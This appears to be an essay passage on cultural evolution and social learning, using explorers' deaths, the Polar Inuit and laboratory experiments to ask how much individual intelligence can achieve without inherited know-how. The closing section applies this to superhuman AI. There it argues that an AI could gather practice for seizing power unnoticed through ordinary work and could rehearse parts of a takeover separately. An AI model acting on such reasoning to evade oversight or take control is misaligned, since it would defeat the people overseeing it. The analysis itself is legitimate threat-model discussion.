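The archaeologist Therkel Mathiassen explained the missing tools differently. He wrote in *Ethnology of the Greenland Eskimos* that the kayak, bow and fish spear had been unknown in the district for several hundred years, probably because wood was so scarce. If he is right, the Polar Inuit may have lacked the materials first, and lost the knowledge only because they had no use for it.

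A kayak found in 1921 at Morris Bay, north of the main Inughuit settlements, casts doubt on such a long gap. Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015), in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, dated pieces of caribou antler from it and got a surprisingly recent result. They concluded that people in the region had kept up their own kayaking tradition until shortly before the colonial period. A shortage of wood might still explain why the tradition ended. It explains the missing fish spears (leisters) less well, because they need only a shaft and some antler or bone, and the Polar Inuit already made harpoons.

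Wood may also have become easier to get by the time the migrants came, because whalers and explorers had been visiting for decades and Kane had abandoned a ship in the ice. If so, the kayak returned quickly because of better supplies as well as better knowledge.

Boyd and colleagues also note that the population shrank while the tools were missing and grew after they returned. But the migrants who brought the tools back also added to the population. LeMoine and colleagues cite an estimate that 38 percent of the population could trace some ancestry to these migrants a century later. Contact with outsiders was also increasing, so it is hard to know how much of the growth was due to kayaks.

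The Polar Inuit survived without the lost tools, though not comfortably. They used nets on long poles to catch little auks, small seabirds that nest on the cliffs in millions, and stored the birds in sealskins for the winter. They also hunted walrus from the edge of the ice. Holtved's oldest informant remembered that in her youth the dogs often starved and the people were frequently destitute.

The case shows fairly well that a small, skilled community can go for decades without tools that would have helped it, and can then get them back by copying. It is much weaker evidence that the Polar Inuit could not have invented a kayak, because nobody has shown that they tried and failed, just as nobody has shown that Franklin's crews tried and failed to hunt seals.

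### The first people in each habitat

An obvious objection to the lost explorer argument is that, if intelligence cannot supply local know-how, it is unclear how anyone first acquired it. The Inuit could learn from earlier generations, but somebody must have spent the first winter in the Arctic with no local teachers. The same is true of almost every place where people live. So either the first settlers worked out how to survive, or they did not need to know very much when they arrived.

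Boyd and colleagues' account of cultural evolution suggests how first settlers could adapt with nobody local to teach them. Most settlers probably came from nearby. A band that moves a little way north each generation meets slightly colder winters and mostly familiar animals, so it can adjust the clothes and weapons it already has. Boyd and colleagues note that improving a reasonably good bow is much easier than designing one from scratch. A small random change to such a bow has about an even chance of improving it, whereas a large change nearly always makes it worse. Franklin's sailors, by contrast, had to switch from living on naval stores to hunting seals at breathing holes in one step.

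The reply also has to allow for failures that nobody recorded. Settlements that died out left no descendants and often little trace. Without written records, Auckland Island would look like a place nobody had tried to settle. A Māori leader named Matioro brought a group there from the Chatham Islands in the 1840s, and they stayed for at least nine years. The British settlers of Hardwicke arrived later and gave up after two and a half years, partly because crops would not grow in the acid peat. Artefacts suggest that Polynesian navigators had visited long before either group. Many bands may likewise have entered the Arctic and starved before one succeeded.

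The reply gives individual intelligence a larger role than some versions of the lost explorer argument do. Someone has to make even a small adjustment first, through insight, luck or error. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, write that when an environment has recently changed, many people may adapt fairly quickly through their own learning and creativity. Others can then copy the best results. Settlers in a new country are in a similar position. This view is hard to reconcile with Henrich's claim that human brains are not very good at solving problems, but it fits the more modest claim that a few people cannot solve enough problems in two years.

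Gradual movement is also a weaker explanation for the first settlement of Australia, because the settlers had to cross the sea and could not encounter its plants a few at a time. They could presumably live on familiar kinds of fish and shellfish while they learned about the interior, but there is no record of how they did it.

The archaeologist Marcy Rockman, who studies how colonists learn a landscape, distinguishes between knowing where resources are and knowing how reliable they are. Newcomers can find the springs and the game trails fairly quickly. It takes much longer to learn how often the springs dry up or the caribou fail to come, because someone has to live through the bad years and pass on what happened. Burke's party fits this pattern. King found the nardoo plant a week after Wills began looking for it, but the men died before they learned to live on it safely. First settlers could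 survive this ignorance if they had other food, or if neighbours they had left behind would take them back.

### How fast the Inuit reached Greenland

The ancestors of today's Canadian and Greenlandic Inuit spread east from Alaska within roughly the last 1,200 years, and their journey looks like a good test of the reply. They covered about 5,000 kilometres to reach West Greenland, where Norse settlers knew of them by the mid-fourteenth century. Some archaeologists think the migration took only a few decades. Others think it took centuries, partly because the few hundred people who set out could hardly have multiplied fast enough to settle so much land in decades. Radiocarbon dating has not resolved the disagreement.

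If the migration took 30 years, people moved their winter home an average of 167 kilometres a year and had to learn about each new place almost as soon as they arrived. If it took 300 years, the average was 17 kilometres a year, and most people could have grown up in country their parents already knew.

The migrants had a lot to learn, whether they moved quickly or slowly. Off Alaska the winter ice keeps cracking open, and hunters can find many kinds of sea mammal in the gaps. Among the Canadian islands the sea freezes almost solid, so fewer species are available and hunters need different techniques. Driftwood is plentiful in the west but scarce further east, where builders used whale bones for rafters. In the far north the midwinter darkness lasts 15 weeks, compared with nine in northern Alaska.

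But they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In his interview with Patel, Henrich attributes their success to a package of tools and social practices, including bows, boats, dogs and sledges. So even a very fast migration would show only that experts in one part of the Arctic could adapt to another part, not how people from a warm country first learned to live in the cold.

They were also not the first people in the region. Others had arrived more than 4,500 years ago, and they were skilled seafarers. Archaeology Magazine's *Paleo-Inuit People Were Accomplished Seafarers* reports that people camped between 4,000 and 4,400 years ago on the islands of Kitsissut, which are more than 30 miles from the nearest shore. Matthew Walls, who also worked on the Morris Bay kayak, estimates that the crossing took 12 to 15 hours of hard paddling. Henrich thinks the later Dorset people, whom the Inuit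 replaced, probably once had better technology and lost some of it as their groups scattered and lost contact with each other. If he is right, settlers can lose some of what the first arrivals knew as well as add to it.

The migrants who brought the kayak back to the Polar Inuit made a shorter journey of the same kind, and much more is known about it. A shaman named Qitdlarssuaq led them. The Canadian Encyclopedia says he probably heard of the Polar Inuit from the interpreter of a British captain searching for Franklin. At least 42 people left Devon Island with him in 1859. They travelled by sledge in spring, hunted in summer to store food, and built houses for the winter. At least 24 turned back after two years, and the rest reached Greenland.

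The journey out went well, but the journeys home were disastrous. Some years later, most of those who had reached Greenland set off for Baffin Island and spent their second winter in a place with too little game. Several died of hunger or in fights, and the others returned to the Polar Inuit. Most of those who had turned back earlier also died in a winter of famine. Within about ten years of setting out, more than half of the original group were dead. They had grown up with the clothes, snow houses and hunting methods that Franklin's men lacked, but they did not know where on the coast they could find enough food that winter.

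## Models and experiments on whether local know-how can be worked out alone

None of the historical cases records a capable party that spent years trying to invent a local technique and failed. Models and laboratory experiments are a partial substitute, because researchers control how many attempts people get, whom they can copy and how soon they see results.

### Rogers's result

In 1988 Alan Rogers published a simple model in which a species able to copy does not necessarily cope better with new places, even though copying usually takes less effort than finding out for oneself. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich use the model in *The cultural evolution of technology* to argue against the cognitive niche hypothesis. In the model, the environment occasionally switches between two states, each with one best behaviour. Learners lose some fitness by finding out which behaviour is currently best, while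 copiers imitate a random member of the population without that loss.

This example uses invented numbers and assumes, for simplicity, that every change in the environment makes all older techniques useless. The right technique brings in 10 units of food and a wrong one brings in nothing. Learning takes time worth 4 units, so a learner always ends up with 6. Each generation copies the previous one, and the environment has a one-in-ten chance of changing between generations.

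When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they could copy is a learner, whose technique is still right nine times out of ten. Copiers therefore average 9 units, and natural selection favours them. As they multiply, they increasingly copy other copiers. The longer the chain of copying back to someone who investigated, the more likely it is that the environment has changed since.

| Share of copiers | Copier's average | Learner's average | Population average |
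|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Half | 8.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Five-sixths | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Nine-tenths | 4.7 | 6.0 | 4.9 |

Copying spreads until five people in six are copiers, the share at which copiers and learners do equally well. The population then averages 6 units, the same as if nobody copied. The average was higher when half the population copied, but copying kept spreading because each copier was still doing better than each learner.

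Pinker, as well as Barrett and colleagues, had argued that social learning lets many people share the effort of one discovery. Boyd and colleagues reply that if saving effort is the only benefit, free riders multiply until that benefit is gone. This result is fairly robust, since *When does selection favor learning from the old?* finds that it still holds when the population is divided into age groups.

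Rogers's result has limited relevance to stranded explorers. It describes the outcome of many generations of selection, whereas an outsider among experts resembles the rare copier in the top row of the table and should copy whatever he can. The model also assumes that anyone who makes the effort to learn individually finds the right behaviour, but the lost explorer argument is about whether a newcomer could do so with the time and resources he had.

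### When copying makes a population better off

Copying can raise the average if people learn for themselves when it is easy and copy when it is hard. Suppose that one person in three finds a lucky clue, such as the tracks of a wounded bear, which reduces the effort of learning from 4 units to 1. If nobody copies, the lucky third earn 9 and the rest earn 6, for an average of 7. If the unlucky copy instead, they earn 7.5, and the average rises to 8. The average rises only if enough people are lucky to keep the pool of techniques up to date. If only one person in six gets the clue, the unlucky earn 6 whether they copy or learn for themselves.

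Boyd and colleagues developed a fuller version of this model, in which selection sets how good a clue must be before a person relies on it. When good clues are rare, most people copy others even if their own observations suggest something else. Boyd and colleagues think Arctic life was like this, because Inuit techniques seem too hard for most people to work out. But they assume this difficulty when they apply the model, so the model is not evidence for it.

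*Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, published in July 2026, describes a model in which copying reliably takes hold only among learners of middling ability relative to the problems they face. Weaker learners produce little worth copying, and stronger ones hardly need to copy. The paper suggests that humans, who are both clever and heavily dependent on teaching, may still fit this pattern because they keep changing their own environment.

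Copying also helps by letting improvements accumulate, and bows are the standard example. A bow varies in length, width, thickness, taper and curvature, among other things, and the best combination depends on the wood available. Boyd and colleagues borrow their reasoning from the biologist Ronald Fisher, who used it in 1930 to explain why large mutations are rarely useful.

Bows can be plotted as points on a map, with length on one axis and thickness on the other. If performance falls steadily with distance from the best possible bow, a change improves your bow only when it lands inside the circle that is centered on the best bow and passes through yours. If the change is tiny, the edge of the circle is nearly straight at that scale, so about half of all directions lead inside. If the change is as large as the distance to the best bow, only a third do. If it is more than twice that distance,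 none do.

Large changes become less likely to succeed as the number of features grows. With ten features instead of two, a random change one-tenth as large as the distance to the best bow still succeeds about 44 percent of the time, but a change as large as the full distance succeeds only about 6 percent. A person who designs a bow from scratch has to make large changes, while someone who starts with a decent bow can make small ones.

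But small changes bring small gains, so it takes many of them to turn a poor bow into an excellent one. A bow maker might manage several in a lifetime, and his children can build on them by copying his last bow instead of starting over. Such improvement could be slow even in societies with metal tools and written records. Boyd and colleagues report that North American blacksmiths took at least a century to turn the European trade axe into the modern felling axe, mainly by adding a heavy, flat back to the head.

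Boyd and colleagues' account of the ship's rudder fits the picture of small steps less neatly, because one of the steps was a jump that at first made steering worse. For centuries European ships steered with large oars mounted on their sides. Shipbuilders in the Baltic then hung a rudder on the stern, apparently by combining a Norse design with the iron hinges of castle and cathedral doors. Large ships with the new rudder were hard to handle because it sat in turbulent water, and builders spent the next few centuries adding masts and reshaping sterns to suit it. The whole development still took more than 500 years and many people, as Boyd and colleagues say.

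People can also improve a technique by copying whoever does best. If your uncle's bow shoots further than yours and is thicker, less tapered and strung with differently plaited sinew, you might copy all three features, although only the plaiting matters. If a neighbour then combines your plaiting with someone else's better limbs, the result may be the best bow yet, without anyone needing to understand why. This works as long as people can see who succeeds, and successful people tend to use better techniques. At Cooper Creek, anyone could see that the Yandruwandha ate nardoo and stayed healthy. A guest who copied everything they did with it would have had a good chance of getting the useful parts right, even without knowing which parts those were.

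### A recipe with ten steps

An invented example gives a rough idea of the problem facing a party without teachers. Suppose a poisonous plant becomes safe only if the cook gets ten yes-or-no choices right, such as whether to soak it, whether to roast it and whether to throw away the water. Only one of the 1,024 (2^10) possible recipes is then safe. Suppose also that all the others are equally harmful, and that it takes three weeks of eating to tell whether a recipe is safe.

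| How the search works | Most tests needed | Longest search |
|---|---|---|
| One party, judging only the whole recipe | 1,024 | 59 years |
| One party, after reasoning has settled five steps | 32 | 96 weeks |
| One party, after reasoning has settled eight steps | 4 | 12 weeks |
| A hundred households dividing up the versions | 1,024 | 33 weeks |
| One party, judging each step separately | 10 | 30 weeks |

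A hundred households are no cleverer than one exploring party, but they can try a hundred versions at once and cover all 1,024 in eleven rounds. Once one household succeeds, the others can copy it.

The households also save time by telling each other about their failures, though less than one might expect. If they chose versions at random and shared only successes, they would need about 32 weeks on average. Also keeping track of what had failed would cut the average to about 17. The 2022 experiment *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* likewise suggests that seeing other people's failures may add little to improving technology.

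In this example, each step that a cook settles by reasoning halves the number of versions left to try, so five correct inferences cut the time needed from 59 years to less than two. A good reasoner can also look for a way to judge the steps one at a time, which saves even more time. He might notice that one step removes a bitter taste and another softens a husk.

But reasoning cannot replace all the trials. A result that shows only whether a version is safe or harmful can at best halve the possibilities, so someone with no other clues needs at least ten such results to pick one version out of 1,024. Ten test groups could produce them in three weeks if the steps are separable, but a person testing the food alone would need 30 weeks, because intelligence cannot make a slow poison act faster. A chemical test that detected the poison in an hour would cut the longest search from 59 years to about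 six weeks of non-stop work, but such tests are products of cumulative culture.

Burke, Wills and King seriously tried to live off the creek for about seven weeks, long enough for two three-week tests. If each man had eaten food prepared a different way, they could have tested six methods. To be sure of finding the safe one, they would still have had to work out eight of the ten steps by reasoning. They were also starving, which made the results harder to interpret. Watching a skilled cook for one afternoon could have taught them most or all of the steps.

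Real recipes are usually more forgiving than this one. If half the right steps remove half the poison, people can improve a recipe gradually, provided they can detect the improvement. There may also be several safe versions, and nardoo may have had no single step that made it safe. Bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, is closer to the example. *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* (Sterelny, 2023) describes how people scrape, grate and wash the root, then leave the starch for a couple of days before cooking it. Richerson and Boyd point out that cyanide does serious harm over the years even in amounts too small to taste. A sensible cook who stopped processing the root once it no longer tasted bitter could therefore still slowly poison her family.

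Pinker's account of human ingenuity depends on feedback of this kind. In a passage that Boyd and colleagues quote, he writes that people's stratagems are "deployed, tested, and fine-tuned by feedback in the lifetime of individuals". A trapper can see by the next morning whether a trap has worked, but the harm from poorly processed manioc can take years to appear. A theory that works well for traps may therefore work badly for slow poisons. The explorers faced both kinds of problem, and their deaths do not show that people are equally bad at solving each.

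### Lone players, groups and bots

Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, compared people working alone with people who could copy one another. They recruited 300 students at Arizona State University to play a computer game for 45 minutes, with the aim of building a totem pole. Players started with six basic resources and could try combinations of up to four items in a virtual workshop to see whether they produced anything new.

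The six resources allowed 209 combinations, and every discovery added more. A player needed at least eight successive discoveries to cut a simple log, and more to carve or paint it. Players in groups of six could see what the others had made and how, but could not talk to them.

Only 18 percent of the lone players built a totem, compared with 87 percent of the players in groups of six. Lone players scored 181 on average, and players in groups of six scored 1,461. The best of the 60 lone players scored 1,250, and 70 percent of the players in the groups did at least as well. Groups of three came in between, and 70 percent of their members built a totem.

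A group of six had six times as many hours of work to draw on, which explains part of the gap. If 18 percent of lone players succeed, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one of any six will. A group whose members worked separately and copied the winner at the end would therefore come fairly close to 87 percent. The extra hours are a weaker explanation for the scores, since most group members matched or beat the best of 60 lone players. Players must have been building on each other's discoveries. But nobody played alone for four and a half hours, so the experiment doesn't show whether one person would eventually have caught up. Derex and Boyd claim only that groups made things too complex for a lone player to invent in the same time.

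The same experiment contains some of the best evidence for the cognitive niche. Derex and Boyd also ran bots, computer programs that combined items at random. No lone bot built a totem, and hardly any bots in groups of six did, even though they could copy successes. Lone humans scored almost twice as much as groups of bots. On their first attempt, the 60 lone players together tried only 20 of the 209 possible combinations, because they had similar ideas about what might work. All 20 failed, but the players' success rate rose as they worked out what the items could do.

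Tooby and Cosmides would expect this, since they think people use general ideas about causes and materials to narrow a search. Reasoning also raised scores more when players could copy one another. Groups of humans scored 15 times as much as groups of bots, while lone humans scored less than four times as much as lone bots. Derex and Boyd warn that the game suited everyday intuitions about objects, and they expect reasoning to help less with something as obscure as building a kayak.

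In another version of the game, players could see what others had made but not how. Of these players, 65 percent built a totem, and none beat the best lone player. Wills was in a similar position after eating nardoo bread at a Yandruwandha camp. He knew the plant could feed people, which was very useful, but he had never seen anyone gather or prepare it and had to work out how to do so himself.

### Wheels that improved faster than their makers' understanding

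In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment that, unlike the totem game, tested whether people understood their own inventions. They asked students in Lille to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which makes 20,736 possible wheels.

Two things affect the wheel's speed. It speeds up more easily if the weights are near the hub, and it gets a better start if they are unevenly balanced so that gravity helps to turn it. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and then passed the last two designs and their speeds to the next student in the chain. The average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students to about 146 for the fifth. The maximum possible speed was about 154.

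After the attempts, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last averaged 4.5. The students' understanding apparently had not improved, even though the wheels had improved a great deal.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, and the wheels improved at about the same rate. Most inherited theories were irrelevant or covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited a theory covering one factor became better at judging that factor and worse at judging the other, probably because they stopped trying wheels from which they could have learned about the other.

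In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the psychologist François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon explain how they came to repeat the study. They suspected that the students knew more than their test scores showed. The Lille test offered three answers for each pair: the first wheel, the second wheel, or no difference. "No difference" was always wrong. Students who assumed that each answer was right about equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time, and lost marks even if they understood the wheel fairly well.

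The Lyon team built their own wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and found that understanding did improve along the chains as the wheels got faster. Their objection explains why the Lille scores were low better than why they didn't rise. If every student had wasted a third of the answers, any growth in understanding should have looked smaller but still been visible.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third run of the task, with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels again got faster. Scores on the prediction test rose only slightly and had no clear relation to speed. But the written theories became more accurate over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because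 people practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

So the claim that understanding did not grow at all in Lille is now doubtful. The link between good theories and fast wheels still does not show which produced the other, since someone who inherits a fast wheel can work out from it why it is fast. The Lille result better supports the more modest claim that people can get close to the best design with an incomplete idea of why it works. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory there received one that mentioned both factors.

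Osiurak and Reynaud, in *The elephant in the room*, argue that most accounts of cumulative technology concentrate on social skills such as imitation and teaching and neglect people's ability to reason about physical objects. They think someone who copies a tool often rebuilds it from an idea of how it works rather than reproducing it blindly. A brain-imaging study from January 2025, *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, supports them by finding that people use this network when they watch others make tools or teach how to make them. If copying takes technical reasoning, it may be a mistake to divide a technique into a part people worked out and a part they copied.

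Neither side in the wheel dispute tested the lost explorer argument directly. In the Lille experiment, five people made 25 attempts between them, but there was no condition in which one person made all 25. A single student might have done just as well, or might have settled early on a partly correct theory and stopped exploring.

### What Hadza bow makers know

Most of these experiments used students and unfamiliar gadgets. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study by Jacob Harris of Arizona State University, Boyd and the anthropologist Brian Wood of people who rely on a traditional technology. The Hadza of Tanzania hunt with bows they make themselves. The researchers asked skilled Hadza bow makers how changes to a bow affect its performance, and compared their answers with the findings of engineers and experimenters.

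The bow makers understood some but not all of these trade-offs. GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology* reports that older men made better bows than younger men but knew no more about why bows work, and that the researchers found no sign that men with more causal knowledge made better bows. Boyd concluded that complex technology can evolve "with only partial causal understanding".

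This is better evidence about real technology than the wheel experiment, since the Hadza depend on their bows for food. But according to Wood, Hadza men are highly proficient bow makers by early adulthood, and if everyone in a sample makes good bows, it is hard to detect whether knowledge improves the bows. A man may also feel in his hands that a bow limb is too stiff without being able to answer a question about stiffness.

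The study also concerns people who inherited a good design rather than those who first developed it. The first person to recurve a bow may have had a good reason that later bow makers did not need to learn. The cognitive niche hypothesis predicts that people will tend to pass on such reasons along with the technique, so the gaps in Hadza knowledge are evidence against it. They are less strong evidence against the weaker claim that someone once worked out the design by reasoning well.

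### When people pass on reasons and when they pass on recipes

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test when people copy and when they reason, rather than which of the two they do. Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, had 1,093 people play an online fishing game in 12 small "cultures" of six generations each. Players chose a bait, saw which fish it caught and left written advice. The researchers passed advice on more often if its author had chosen good bait. In half of the cultures, each bait tended to catch the same fish in every generation, while in the other half, the fish that each bait tended to catch were swapped every generation.

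By the last generation, 96 percent of the messages in the stable cultures mentioned bait and only 24 percent mentioned fish, so players were passing on a recipe. In the changing cultures, 79 percent mentioned fish, so the next generation knew what to aim for but had to find the right bait themselves. Many players there also explained which bait caught which fish, but their explanations were often out of date by the time anyone read them. Performance improved over the generations only where the environment was stable.

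The result suggests that each hypothesis may describe some environments better than others. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, also argue that someone who knows only the recipe is in trouble when conditions change. If the usual wood runs out, a bow maker who knows why it was good can look for something similar. Causes that seldom change, such as how sinew takes tension, are worth passing on even when recipes are not. Still, players in this game learned which fish were really valuable only through the advice, so the game shows how knowledge can spread under the researchers' selection more than how people choose what to teach.

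Copying successful people can also preserve a bad idea. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, asked 480 people to feed nine virtual plants blue, yellow or red nutrients. Red cost five times as much as blue and worked no better, so the best solution was one blue nutrient for each plant. People played in chains of four generations of three people each, and from the second generation on they could choose whose advice to follow.

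Scores rose by about 17 points with each generation when the plants were grey, but did not measurably improve when they were coloured. Many people with coloured plants matched the nutrients to the colours, giving red to red plants and a mixture of red and blue to purple ones, which cost about five times as much as the best solution. These players chose to copy the highest scorer 78 percent of the time, slightly more often than players with grey plants did. But nearly everyone found the matching idea attractive, so they tried fewer alternatives and had fewer solutions to choose from when copying.

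A newcomer who reasons alone may keep making the same plausible mistake, as happened with the coloured plants. Local people can share a mistake too, so a tradition may include useless steps. A stranded party that cannot tell which steps matter is usually safer copying all of them than leaving some out, even though this wastes effort.

### Skills and the amount there is to know

Sterelny, a philosopher, thinks that Boyd, Richerson, Henrich and other cultural evolutionists overstate the importance of recipes. Removing cyanide from manioc follows a recipe, because a cook can repeat the same steps each time. Making a stone axe is a skill, because stones vary too much for any fixed list of steps to work. Tracking is also a skill, and after years of practice a good tracker can read combinations of prints that she has never seen, in poor light and on unfamiliar ground. People cannot learn such skills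 just by copying someone's movements. They need practice, advice, a chance to fail safely and some understanding of what they are doing.

Sterelny draws a different lesson from the deaths of Burke and Wills than Boyd and colleagues do. He thinks an observant person could have discovered any one of the facts local people knew, but no individual could have discovered all of them alone, because there were so many and each takes time to learn. Foragers often know hundreds of plants, and sometimes thousands, including how they look in different seasons and what they are good for. If a newcomer needed a week to learn each plant, 500 plants would take almost ten years.

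This fits the historical cases rather well. King found the nardoo plant by himself, and John Ross's men worked out that snow would insulate a canvas shelter, though they never mastered building a proper snow house. But the explorers needed a great many such discoveries within a few weeks or winters. On this view, they were intelligent enough to solve most of the individual problems but ran out of time.

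Sterelny thinks difficulty matters as well as volume. He considers it extremely unlikely that one person could get from a sharpened stick to the Inuit fishing spear, with its barbs and three bound prongs, because each improvement is a considerable challenge in itself. The Polar Inuit lacked this spear, among other tools, for decades.

He also doubts that technology mostly improves by small steps towards a fixed target, as in the map of bows. An invention can open up new possibilities as well as improve an old design. String, for example, lets people make snares, nets, bags, fitted clothes and bindings for tools. Knowing more also makes it easier to learn and invent. A sailor who could splice rope and sew canvas started with an advantage, which may be partly why the *Grafton* castaways managed so well.

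### What tasks lasting minutes can show about survival

The totem game lasted 45 minutes, and a session with the wheel in Gothenburg took 20 to 35 minutes. Franklin's men had about nineteen months beside King William Island before they left their ships. Laboratory results cannot be scaled up to predict what capable people would learn in that time, partly because the tasks are much easier than survival in some ways and much harder in others.

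The experimental tasks are easier than the explorers' problems because mistakes do little harm and results come quickly. A totem player could press the button as often as he liked, and a wheel took less than a minute to roll down the track. Nobody went hungry after a failed attempt or had to wait three weeks for the result. If lone players still fall behind groups in these conditions, slow and dangerous trials should widen the gap. Saral and colleagues note that people improve their solutions more slowly when results are noisy or delayed, as they were at Cooper Creek.

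The tasks are harder because they remove most of what people normally use to solve practical problems. Högberg and colleagues complain that their participants moved the weights with sliders on a screen and never handled the wheel, and that some did not at first notice the real one in front of them. The researchers chose the wheel because it was unfamiliar, whereas sailors had years of experience with rope, wood and cloth. Students playing for a few dollars or a cinema ticket are also less motivated than people trying to stay alive, and 45 minutes leaves no time to sleep on a problem, watch an animal for a season or practise a movement until it becomes easy.

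An experiment on baskets suggests that people can work out much more alone when the task is familiar. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* reports that people with no training could plan and build a workable basket, and that those who worked alone improved theirs over several attempts. It attributes this to their ability to predict what a change would do. Someone who finds a discarded tool may be able to work out how it was made, but this gets harder as the tool becomes more complicated. A basket is a simple carrier made of easily worked materials, and a kayak is far more complicated.

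The experiments are therefore good evidence that groups can build on discoveries faster than individuals, that people can improve things they only half understand, and that human reasoning makes any search far more efficient than random trial and error. They are poor evidence of how long one person would need to learn a particular skill. A closer test of the lost explorer argument would give one person as many attempts as a whole chain gets, use real materials, delay the results by days, and let some people watch an expert.

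## Arguments over whether the explorers' deaths bear on superhuman AI

Franklin's sailors, the Netsilik and the students who built virtual totems all had human brains, unlike a superhuman AI, a hypothetical system that reasons better than any human in nearly all domains. Some writers have nevertheless used the lost explorers to argue that such a system would be less powerful than its intelligence suggests, because it would lack the inherited knowledge people rely on.

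### Levy and the "Martian" intuition

The philosopher Neil Levy sets out this argument at length in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), which responds to fears of a "singularity", a rapid growth in machine intelligence that leaves people far behind. Levy thinks it likely that machines will become much more intelligent than people this century, which is one sense of the word. He doubts that this would lead directly to a singularity in the more worrying sense, in which machines control humanity's fate as humans now control the fate of gorillas.

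The argument depends on a distinction between intelligence, a brain's problem-solving power, and intellectual mastery, what someone can work out and do. Levy thinks human intelligence is not much more impressive than a gorilla's or a baboon's, and that human mastery comes mainly from cumulative culture. He finds the opposite view in Pinker and calls it the Martian model, after the novel and film *The Martian*, whose stranded hero survives by scientific ingenuity. People with "Martian intuitions" credit human success to intelligence, so they expect a more intelligent machine to be even more successful.

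Levy's main evidence against the Martian model is the fate of Franklin and of Burke and Wills. He also cites an experiment in which researchers showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with a rake, but held it tines down, so many sweets slipped through. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and did better, while the children tended to copy the researchers. Levy infers that, for humans, copying local methods has usually worked better than trying to improve on them. He adds that human mastery has grown enormously in the last 50,000 years, although human intelligence has probably changed much less since the species appeared about 200,000 years ago.

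A machine could therefore exceed human intelligence and still lack what made humans successful. Levy acknowledges that such a machine could still be dangerous, since people outcompete birds without being able to fly. But he argues that the Martian intuition is a poor reason to expect a more intelligent machine to overpower people.

Levy considers whether intelligence alone might be enough. People tend to look for evidence that supports their own views and depend on rivals to find the flaws. Designers could build an AI without this bias, so it might not need rivals. Levy replies that no amount of processing power removes the need for shortcuts. Even choosing a restaurant could involve the price, the weather, the distance and any number of other things, so every reasoner has to decide what to ignore. He adds that the bias may be useful in a group, because people committed to a theory defend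 it and attack its rivals more thoroughly than neutral judges would.

If the world instead stopped changing, an AI could absorb everything people had already learned, and its greater intelligence would give it the advantage. Levy thinks this is unlikely, because the world is changing quickly and AI would probably speed up the change. But Richerson and Boyd's theory, which he relies on, also implies that very rapid change makes copying less useful, since other people's techniques go out of date. If AI speeds up change enough, individual intelligence should matter more. Levy answers that the internet may let people copy quickly enough to keep up, but he doesn't estimate how fast the change or the copying would be.

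Levy also overstates what the historical cases show. He writes that Burke and Wills refused help from people they thought inferior, but Wills went to live in a Yandruwandha camp, and he, Burke and King all later tried to rejoin it. He names roasting as the step they missed, but the enzyme in nardoo withstands high temperatures. He says Franklin's crews were unable to work out how to survive, but nobody knows how hard they tried. People may still depend heavily on culture, but these deaths cannot show, as he claims, that no one could ever come up with all the innovations needed to live in such places.

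Levy concedes that he sees no obstacle in principle to AI systems acquiring culture. He thinks they might improve on human culture, for instance by simulating many variations of a practice and keeping the best, and could then surpass people through culture and intelligence together. In a footnote, he adds that books may not contain everything a culture knows. If know-how cannot be fully put into statements, as he believes, an AI might need a suitable body to acquire some of it. He concludes that nothing he has said amounts to "anything like a decisive argument" that the singularity will not happen or will be benign.

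Once Levy grants that AI could have culture, his optimism depends on a different argument, that groups reason better when their members think differently. AI systems would therefore have a reason to keep people around, and in good enough condition to contribute ideas. But Levy admits that the systems might get that variety by building different kinds of AI. Even if they needed some human thinkers, they might not need billions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a much worse outcome, in which machines produce most culture, and people are no longer needed to make it and no longer benefit from it. Both outcomes are scenarios, and the history of exploration does not support one over the other.

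If people gained power over gorillas mainly through cumulative culture, the most worrying machines would be those that accumulate knowledge faster than people do, even if no individual machine were especially clever. Levy's account of human success therefore shifts the worry to a different kind of AI but doesn't remove it.

### Whether a takeover needs practice

*Limits to Learning*, posted on the forum LessWrong after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, applies the same view of human success to the idea that an AI might suddenly seize power. It argues that a lack of data limits any intelligence, whether in a brain or a computer. It draws on scaling laws, the measured relationships between a language model's performance, its size and the amount of its training data. The essay treats a model's size as how much it thinks and its data as how much it has observed, and argues that extra thinking brings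 diminishing returns without new observations. It asks readers whether they would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to all the research papers of the next fifty years.

Nobody has ever taken over the world, so an AI would have no example to copy. According to the essay, it would have to get the data it needed "by trying and conspicuously failing". The essay questions whether even a superhuman AI could practise in secret without first having practised secrecy. It makes a similar point about an AI trying to improve its own code, where a mistake could destroy the system.

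The claim that an AI would need practice is more convincing than the claim that people would notice it practising. An AI that works as a salesman, programmer or political adviser would get daily feedback on how to persuade people, find flaws in software and influence organisations. Nobody would recognise a lost sale as failed practice for a takeover. The AI might also be able to practise parts of a takeover separately, which would save it many attempts, as judging one step at a time did in the invented recipe. It would still have to combine the parts without a rehearsal, and nobody knows how much of the difficulty lies in combining them.

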